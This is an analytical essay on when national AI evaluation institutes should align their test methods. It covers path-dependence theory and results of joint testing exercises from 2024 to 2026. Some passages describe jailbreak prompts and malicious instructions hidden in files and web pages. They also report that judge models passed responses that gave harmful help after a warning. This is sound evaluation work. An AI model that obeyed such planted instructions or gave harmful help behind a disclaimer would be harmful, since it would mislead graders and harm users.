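# When should national AI evaluation bodies align their methods?

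## National AI evaluation bodies and how methods become hard to change

A national AI evaluation body is a government institute or office that tests advanced AI models. Much of the testing is for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and several other countries also have such bodies.

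National AI evaluation bodies are only a few years old. They are still deciding how to test, which results call for action, and what their terms mean. When they decide these separately, their results become hard to compare. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, noted in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that evaluations of the same model can reach different conclusions if they use different risk categories, benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

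One answer is that the bodies should agree on methods during the scoping phase, when each body decides what to test, which decision the test will inform and which terms to use. The argument, which could be wrong, is that after this phase each body has software, records and perhaps laws that tie it to its own way of working.

### The bodies and their network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven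 forward*. The membership was the same in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, as AISI reported in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members have also run joint tests.

The Network has little formal authority. Just before its first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that it was not a standard-setting body and had no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it as a group of entities and hardly an entity itself. The Network has since gained a coordinator, but its guidance still consists of recommendations.

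Most of the members' own bodies have limited powers too. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers that don't sign have no obligations to the centre. The European Union is the main exception, since its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose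 model itself and fine the company that provides it.

The bodies' dependence on companies' goodwill can limit what they share with one another. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that a company may stop giving information to its own national body if it sees its secrets shared too widely, unless the law compels it. Governments can also interrupt access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers, reportedly because it wanted US systems secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Had the request stood,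 British and American testers could have had few unreleased American models in common, even if their methods were identical.

Secrecy is a more ordinary obstacle, because other bodies cannot match a procedure that has not been published. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on models, has no permanent director and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

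NIST also instructs the American centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. The centre can still agree on methods with other bodies, but these instructions give it a reason to prefer that the others adopt American ones. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the Network's discussions, and noted how much of the members' preliminary consensus reflected the centre's own work.

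China, which trains some of the world's most capable models, is outside the Network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist including the Chinese government, despite its apparent willingness to take part in international work on AI, and suggested bringing in Chinese university centres or individual researchers as associates or observers. China has also been building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains its own safety benchmark. CAISSI also tests Chinese models, under a mandate to assess the systems of "adversaries", and this summer it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even if the Network's members agreed completely, the world would therefore still have at least two families of methods.

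### Protocols, thresholds and terminology

An evaluation protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, including the items, prompts, settings, tools the model may use, number of attempts and scoring. Small differences in protocol can produce large differences in results. If a model solves a hacking task one time in five, a body that allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. A body that allows ten independent attempts and requires only one success will record a success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both results are correct, but a minister who sees only the headlines might think the bodies had tested different models.

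A threshold is a value at which a duty, a safeguard or a decision takes effect. The best-known thresholds refer to training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as the emerging trigger for extra scrutiny. Belfield explained that governments would rather regulate by what a model can do, but often learn that only after training or even after release, so they chose compute as an indirect measure that a developer can state in advance.

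Thresholds also have the weakest case for harmonisation. How much risk a country will accept is a political question, which Thurnherr would leave to each jurisdiction, as would Adan and colleagues. Two countries can agree on how to measure something and still set different thresholds for it, just as they can share a definition of blood alcohol and set different limits for drivers.

Terminology looks like the easiest of the three. At the end of September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). It has already reached test methods, in NIST's 24 November draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating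 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where uplift means the extra ability a person gains from using a system. In the same month the World Internet Conference used "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, in its older sense of a future system that might escape human control.

A one-line glossary entry fixes a difference of that kind, but not one where two definitions cover different things. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for compute, while Belfield defines it as the models with the largest training compute so far. A smaller model that is very good at biology would count as frontier AI under the first definition but not the second, so statistics based on the two definitions would not match.

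### Five stages of a method

A test method can pass through five stages, and the cost of changing it usually rises at each.

| Stage | What happens | What a change of method costs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The body decides what to test, for which decision and in which terms | Redrafting a plan |
| Piloting | The body tries the method on a few models and invites criticism | Rewriting some items and software |
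| Routine use | The body runs the method on new models and keeps the results | Retraining staff, and redoing old results or losing the comparison with them |
| Reference in law or contract | A statute, a regulation or a contract names the method, or a value that depends on it | An amendment or a renegotiation as well |
| Mutual recognition | Another country accepts the results in place of its own test | The consent of every partner as well |

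AI testing in late 2026 has examples at nearly every stage. For scoping, France's evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to work out first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. NIST's draft on uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so it is still easy to change. The agreements between CAISSI and developers support routine testing.

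Contracts that name test methods may come sooner than planned. Six American companies have agreed with the White House to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, but an auditor's contract has to say what the auditor will check. If it names a test method, that method will have paying users before the national bodies have agreed on one.

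Mutual recognition is mostly an aspiration. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and explore recognition gradually. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements in the area covering mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement.

The stages usually, but not always, come in this order. Legislators wrote compute thresholds into rules while, according to Belfield, the technical details of capability tests were still being developed. So a threshold may be fixed in law while the accompanying test protocol is still a rough draft, and "the scoping phase" can happen at different times for different parts of one country's system.

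This section tests the claim that scoping is the main opportunity for evaluation bodies to align their methods. Under this claim, bodies can still agree later, but such agreement is rare, far more expensive, or leaves them with much less in common. Cases in which laboratories or regulators agreed on methods after years of routinely using different ones, at a bearable cost, would count against the claim.

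Thurnherr gives several good reasons for agreement: developers would face fewer conflicting demands, companies would have less reason to move to the laxest jurisdiction, and small institutes could avoid repeating one another's work. The same paper also identifies two risks of agreeing early. An institute may find it harder to correct a strategy once it has shared it with several partners. Agreement also reduces duplication, which is useful in a young field because several teams with different methods can catch an error that a single shared method would repeat everywhere.

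### Why an early choice can last

Economists have theories about how early choices persist. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the standard typewriter keyboard as its example. The layout took shape in the 1870s, when designers wanted to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists then learned it, employers bought the machines their typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. By the time jamming was no longer a problem, August Dvorak's rival layout had to compete with one that typists already knew. David calls this path dependence, meaning that the present choice depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present merits. It may lead to lock-in, a state in which no single user would gain enough from changing methods to make the change worthwhile.

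*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models this mechanism. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Someone who prefers A by d and gains k per earlier adopter will choose B once B leads by more than d/k adopters. With d = 10 and k = 0.5, a lead of 21 is enough. From then on, both kinds of adopter choose B, and its lead only grows. The random order of arrival eventually gives one technology such a lead, but nobody can tell at the outset which one it will be, or whether it will be the one that would have served everyone best.

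Something like Arthur's increasing returns applies to evaluation bodies. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Thurnherr expects such sharing to help newer institutes contribute sooner. Each institute that writes its tests for Inspect makes the software more useful to the next one. But institutes can use the same software without sharing test items or scoring rules, so the pressure to align is stronger for tools than for the rest of a protocol.

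Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, modelled whether an industry could stay with an old standard that all its firms would prefer to leave. In their model, this cannot happen if the firms have the same preferences and know everything about one another, because each firm switches knowing that the others will follow. If each is unsure how much the others want to switch, all may wait for another to go first, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. Talking beforehand solves the problem when every firm would gain from switching. When some would gain and others would lose a little, talking can make the problem worse, because the reluctant firms reveal that they will not follow.

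That result is fairly encouraging for a network whose main activity is discussion. It predicts that meetings will be enough when all the members want the same change and only doubt one another, but will achieve less when one member would have to give up its method for another's.

Users of different systems can also connect them without replacing either one. *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (David and Bunn, 1988) studies the early electricity industry, in which direct-current and alternating-current systems competed. The rotary converter, a machine that turned one kind of current into the other, let companies join the two systems and keep using their old equipment. In testing, a converter can be a formula, a device or a procedure that lets people use results from different methods together. It makes late alignment easier, but it also reduces the pressure to settle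 on a single method, so the methods may stay different for longer.

### How often is lock-in a real loss?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys*. The evidence that Dvorak's layout was much faster came largely from US Navy trials during the Second World War. They found that these trials were badly documented and that Dvorak, who held the patent, was probably involved in them. In a more careful government study in 1956, experienced typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved less than colleagues who had received extra training on the ordinary keyboard. If the old layout was about as good as the new one, people lost little by staying with it.

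Their later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), generalised the objection by distinguishing three situations. In the first, early events shape an outcome that is as good as any other. In the second, they lead to an outcome that people later regret but could not have known to avoid. In the third, people settle for something inferior even though a better choice was known and feasible. Only the third is an avoidable failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that well-documented examples of it are very hard to find. When a better technology exists, somebody usually stands to profit from it and can subsidise early users, rent out equipment or sell a converter.

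David replied in *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for "Historical Economics"* (2001) that path dependence describes how a process unfolds and does not imply market failure. An outcome that people come to regret is worth studying even if nobody chose foolishly. He also thought that the critics had set a test almost no case could pass, since the people who make the early choices seldom have the information that would show they were choosing badly.

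The objection is a reason not to assume that differences between national methods are a harmful mistake. Some methods may be equally good, and some may suit different decisions. But the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on is weak for evaluation bodies, because no company owns the common protocol and earns more when another government adopts it. If a switch would help the ten members as a group but burden the one that switches, someone has to deliberately arrange compensation for that member.

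### Early knowledge is poor

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that applies to when evaluation bodies should align their methods. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee well enough which changes it needs. By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could later correct, and to keep the cost of correction low, rather than to decide as early as possible.

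This dilemma complicates the case for aligning test methods during scoping. An agreement in 2023 on how to test chatbots would have been little help in testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools), which the Network has put at the top of its list for future guidance. An early agreement on the wrong method would also be hard to undo. The dilemma is less serious for some parts of a method than for others. Bodies can probably agree early to record their settings, keep full logs and define their terms. It is much harder to know which tasks will reveal a dangerous ability in a system that does not exist yet.

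### A worked example

A simple rule shows how these forces combine. Suppose a body is considering whether to give up its own method for a common one. It switches if

b × m > r × n + f

where b is the gain from each future comparison that the common method makes possible, m is the number of such comparisons, r is the cost of redoing one past result, n is the number of past results still in use, and f is the fixed cost of changing tools and rules. The numbers here are invented, and one can read the unit as a week of staff time.

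Let b = 0.5, m = 60, r = 1 and f = 5. The gain from switching is 0.5 × 60 = 30. With 10 past results in use, the cost is 10 + 5 = 15, so the body switches. With 40 in use, the cost is 45, so it keeps its current method. It does so because it has used the method more, not because the method has improved. The gain equals the cost at n = (30 − 5)/1 = 25 past results.

How long the body can wait to switch methods depends on how long its old results stay useful. Suppose it produces 20 results a year. If every result stays in use for good, the number in use, n, passes 25 after fifteen months, and the case for acting during scoping or piloting is strong. If each result stops mattering after a year, n never rises above 20. It therefore stays below 25, and the body could switch in its second year or its tenth.

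AI models go out of date quickly, which suggests a small n. A test of a withdrawn model is little help in deciding about the next release. The World Internet Conference also recommends fresh review after major updates. But old results remain useful for some purposes. AISI publishes a report on trends in frontier AI, and a trend line needs several years of results from the same method, or from methods that someone has worked out how to compare. A body that mainly advises on releases may therefore remain free to change its methods for much longer than one that tracks progress over time.

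A law can raise f, the fixed cost of switching. If a statute names the old method and f rises from 5 to 15, the total cost with n at 20 becomes 35, and the window for switching closes even though few old results are in use. A conversion formula can lower r, the cost of carrying over each old result. With 40 old results, halving r reduces the total from 45 to 25, and the body switches. But if the formula already gives the body most of the comparisons it wants, b, the benefit of switching, falls too, and the body has little reason to switch.

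The rule also reproduces excess inertia. Suppose the 60 comparisons happen only if a partner institute also switches, and the body thinks this will happen with probability p. The expected gain is 30p. With n = 10, the body switches only if p is more than one half. If two institutes in that position each think the other has a 40% chance of switching, neither will switch, although each would have a net gain of 15 if both did. A credible promise to switch by either institute could be enough to make both switch.

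What the arithmetic cannot supply is the real size of these quantities, or whether bodies reason this way at all. For that one has to look at what happened when laboratories, regulators and standards committees faced the same choice. Five questions make such histories comparable:

- What had each party already fixed before they agreed?
- When did agreement come, measured against the five stages?
- What forced it: a scandal, a law, a trade interest, a technical failure, or plain persuasion?
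- What did the change cost, and who paid?
- What stayed different afterwards?

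## Joint tests by national institutes, 2024 to 2025

Members of the Network held three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. The exercises resemble interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing and compare results. They were small, and the institutes wanted to learn about their methods more than about the models. The exercises show which differences between national methods people can foresee while planning and which appear only during testing.

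### The pilot: an error and a choice

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Their engineers met weekly, recorded their settings and used two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported all three institutes' results on two public benchmarks in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers will sometimes make things up.

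| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| SQuAD2.0 prompt | Four examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

The institutes intended to run GSM8K the same way. Each put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to parsing, the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to the limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A parser that accepts only a bare number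 may reject "18 dollars", and a low token limit can cut the model off before it reaches its answer, so the software can record a failure on a problem the model was able to solve. Fixing these details raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The margins in the table match the standard errors expected from 1,319 questions, and by that measure the difference is about twice its standard error. The difference might be due to chance or to the worked examples, since the British institute apparently used different ones.

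The British and American scores on SQuAD2.0 were 9.4 points apart, too large a gap to be due to chance. The institutes had deliberately used different prompts to see how much prompting affected the results, and the American team had spent extra time improving its prompt. SQuAD2.0 answers are scored with F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it contains). If the right answer is "1066" and the model writes "in October 1066", recall is 1 but precision is only 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. A prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer can raise the score even if the model understands the passage no better.

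All three institutes were trying to measure the same quantity on GSM8K, and the gap came from an error in Singapore's software that comparison could remove. On SQuAD2.0, each institute correctly measured something different. The British score shows how the model does with plain instructions, and the American score shows how it does after an expert has worked on the prompt, so debugging will not make them agree. Evaluators call the expert's work elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Testing how often ordinary users will get invented answers requires little elicitation, while testing whether a determined attacker could get dangerous help requires a great deal. To decide which of these they are measuring, the institutes have to know which decision the test will inform.

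Nobody could have told the error from the choice by looking at the scores alone, since both appeared as gaps of several points between competent laboratories. The institutes could tell them apart because they had kept records and were willing to show one another their code.

### Ten languages, February 2025

The American institute had also run a pilot benchmark in fourteen languages. Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked reasoning in the prompts was all in English. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests more balanced.

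Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated all or some of 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people at the institutes then graded the responses in languages they knew.

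Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to these prompts only about half the time.

The judge model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. These figures are hard to compare across languages because different people graded each language. The judge may have been worse at Japanese, or the Japanese graders may have been stricter. But Vij and colleagues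 found that when a prompt got different grades in English and another language, the responses themselves differed in over 80% of cases.

Some prompts also tested different things in different countries. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016, so helping would not have violated copyright in Canada, though the poem is still protected in Britain. Evaluators call the ability or tendency that a test is meant to measure its construct. Although this prompt was perfectly translated, it did not measure its construct in Canada.

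The UK led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public benchmark, in two languages. It also ran the model ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand and used Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) that this made review faster than in the pilot, but that graders still disagreed about what counted as acceptable, despite detailed guides and long discussion.

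### AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the Network published the results to accompany its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models served as judges, with human graders as a check. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller one passed 14% to 35%, with a mean of 23%. One judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Each model was run only once in each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

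The pass rate is also hard to interpret because it mixes safety with competence. When a request was malicious, an agent passed only if it refused outright. When a request was harmless, an agent generally failed if it refused or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents got about 30% of the harmless tasks wrong. Both models seemed better in Farsi than in English at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, but the Canadian team suspected that they were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the models will become more vulnerable to such instructions as their Farsi improves.

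Graders also disagreed about what counted as a safe action. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Canadian team reported a 57.1% pass rate for the larger model in English, while the French team reported 60%. The teams may have used different denominators, since 89 passes out of 156 tasks is 57.1%, and excluding eight tasks as impossible to grade would make it 60%.

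In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and the easier Intercode, which has 79 tasks. They began from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected results most. One model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench. Rewording the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit added almost no successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

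On about half of the Intercode tasks (39 of 79 for one model and 45 for the other), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The results would therefore have depended heavily on whether one success in ten attempts counted as a pass.

### What independent software catches

If all three institutes had used Singapore's original GSM8K code in the pilot, they would probably all have reported about 90%, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm that figure. They found the bug because they had written or configured their software separately. Thurnherr described this benefit of duplicated work, which has to be weighed against the time that members saved once they all worked in Inspect.

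Separate software cannot catch every mistake, however. One Intercode prompt told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that copied the task would have had the same problem. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of the other's. More capable models might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understated what the tested models could do. The testers found these faults by reading transcripts, which a single institute could also have done.

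Singapore and South Korea made a more deliberate comparison in 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 office and customer-service tasks, six from each institute, in which an agent could leak private data without anyone attacking it. The institutes agreed on the tasks, the scoring criteria, the judge model and the main features of the agent software. Then each built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely.

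| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results are within five points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks, which had 35 good runs out of 60 in Singapore and 21 in Korea. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and almost all of it came from whether the agent completed the task correctly. Both institutes found that B handled the data safely in at least 98% of those runs. They would have given a minister the same advice about the model's safety on these tasks but different advice about its usefulness.

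Baek and colleagues took the variation as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software. Part of the variation arose because the institutes set different limits on run length and left unfinished runs out of their percentages. Singapore stopped an agent after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, in both cases only to prevent endless runs. On Korea's tasks, Model C completed the work correctly in 65.4% of the runs that Singapore counted and 50% of those that Korea counted. Singapore had excluded eight unfinished runs, while Korea had excluded none. Counting those eight as failures lowers Singapore's figure to 56.7% and removes more than half of the gap.

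### When the differences came to light

The GSM8K case counts against the idea that scoping is the main time to align. If the three institutes had agreed in September 2024 to test Llama on GSM8K with eight worked examples and written reasoning, their scores would still have differed by more than five points, even with all three following the agreement. The agreement would not have specified the parser, because nobody yet knew that it mattered. The institutes learned this by running the test in the piloting stage.

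As the institutes learned from these tests, they agreed on more of their methods in advance, but never on all of them. The pilot report proposed that institutes register their experimental plans beforehand, members agreed on prompts before the February hacking tests, and the Network has since put some of these lessons into written guidance. Singapore and Korea had both taken part in two earlier exercises and planned their 2026 test closely, but the rule on unfinished runs still affected their results.

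The institutes could have resolved other differences in the scoping phase. They could have decided how much effort to put into the SQuAD2.0 prompt, and a lawyer could have spotted the problem with *The Waste Land*. Seah and colleagues recommended spending time at the start on tasks whose intent is unclear, so that graders in different countries apply the same standard. So the scoping phase is a good time to settle what a test is for and what counts as a pass, but agreeing on software details requires a trial run.

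None of this shows that waiting would have done much harm. The institutes fixed the GSM8K error within weeks and kept their own platforms, and no law, contract or long series of results depended on the 89.9% figure. If Singapore had reported scores from the same software for five years, the difficulty of correcting them would have depended on what it had saved. With full logs, it could easily have run a corrected parser over the old responses. Where the token limit had cut a response short, it would have had to run the model again, if the model was still available.

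### Joint testing in 2026

Joint testing continued in 2026 on a smaller scale. The Singapore–Korea study involved two members, compared with nine in the July 2025 exercise. AISI did not announce a fourth exercise in its report on the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, wrote that the United States "withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that the Network's coordinating role was becoming nominal. Official sources support only part of this. The American institute helped lead the pilot and analyse the February 2025 hacking tests. But *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not list it among the participants in the language exercise, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list it for the agent exercise. A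 later Singapore AISI post, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, mentions nine other members in the agent exercise, which would include the United States, but the exercise's own report names only eight besides Singapore. The United States contributed indirectly, as the hacking tests used the US centre's version of Cybench.

The United States helped run the first joint testing exercise, had a small part in the second and did not participate in the third. It is still a member of the Network, and its centre hosted the December 2025 meeting, as NIST confirmed in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). None of these official accounts records a formal US withdrawal from joint testing.

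Most newer plans involve only two countries. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with about 30 people, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*. In the same month the UK and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, as the Cabinet Office announced in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two-country plans are easier to organise than an exercise for ten members, but each compares only two sets of methods, and ten members make 45 possible pairs.

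## The institutes' first shared guidance, 2026

While joint testing shrank, the Network began writing down what its members agreed on. After a meeting in December 2025, it published a list of principles in February 2026 and a guidance document in July. The July document is the Network's most detailed agreement on methods so far, though nobody has to follow it.

### From San Diego to Seoul

The American centre hosted the other members and industry representatives in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the eight areas of consensus and five open questions that resulted from the meeting.

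Members agreed that evaluators should state an objective before testing, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and fit the test conditions to the objective. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, describe each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, report uncertainty estimates, and consider different languages and cultures. Few institutes would object to these eight points. None specifies a number or a particular procedure, so two institutes could follow them all and still test the same model in very different ways.

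One of the harder questions left open was whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Others were what testers with little money should do first, how much testers should disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

By July, individual institutes had published answers to three of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems and France about priorities. AISI reported from Seoul that Canada argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but for withholding sensitive material such as biological or cyber test data and insights into jailbreaks. These papers give national views, and the choice of priorities is still an open question in the Network's own guidance. AISI mentioned no similar papers on risk models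 or report templates.

### What the July guidance fixes

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, such as companies and non-profits, that run tests other people have built.

Several members had been running automated tests since at least 2024, so they were well past the scoping stage. New outside evaluators are still at that stage, as are many of the auditors that American developers have promised to hire. The Network was therefore trying to align newcomers before they settled on their own methods. It did not require its members to change anything, which helps explain why they could agree so easily.

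| Part of the method | What the Network recommends | What evaluators still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Define it precisely before testing, and measure its components separately | The definition |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria and graders for every model in a comparison | The criteria and graders |
| Prompts and settings | Match them to the objective and record them | Whether all models get the same prompt or each gets the one that suits it best |
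| Test items | Use separate sets for exploring (2 to 5 items), tuning (70–80% of items) and final evaluation (20–30%) | Which items go into each set, and the exact shares |
| Attempts | Run several per item and state the rule for combining them | The number of attempts and the rule |
| Versions | Label each version of a test | What counts as a major change |
| Logs | Keep full records of the model's and the judge's work, with all settings | How much to publish |

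Institutes can still differ on everything in the right-hand column. The Network wants protocols to support comparison "across models, versions, or time points", but the list omits evaluators. If one institute used a strict grader for every model it tested and another used a lenient one, each would have a consistent series of results, but their scores would not be comparable.

The rule for combining attempts can matter even more. The model in the earlier example solves a hacking task one time in five, so its average success rate is 20%. Given ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of passing if one success is enough, but less than a 1% chance if most attempts must succeed. The Network mentions all three kinds of rule and leaves the choice to the evaluator, who should pick the one that fits what the test is meant to measure and report that choice.

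The recommendation on logs makes such differences much less serious. If an institute has kept logs of all ten attempts, anyone with access to them can work out the result under any of the three rules. This recommendation is probably the most useful part of the guidance to have agreed early, because nobody can recreate a missing log once a developer has withdrawn the model.

Splitting the test items, so that testers choose a prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, prevents a common error in elicitation. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 40 questions, and chance alone decides which questions the model gets right with each prompt. If the average score is 50%, the best of the 20 will still score about 65%, and the extra 15 points will be due to chance.

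The drawback is that the final set can be very small. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks, so a 20–30% share leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. The Network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

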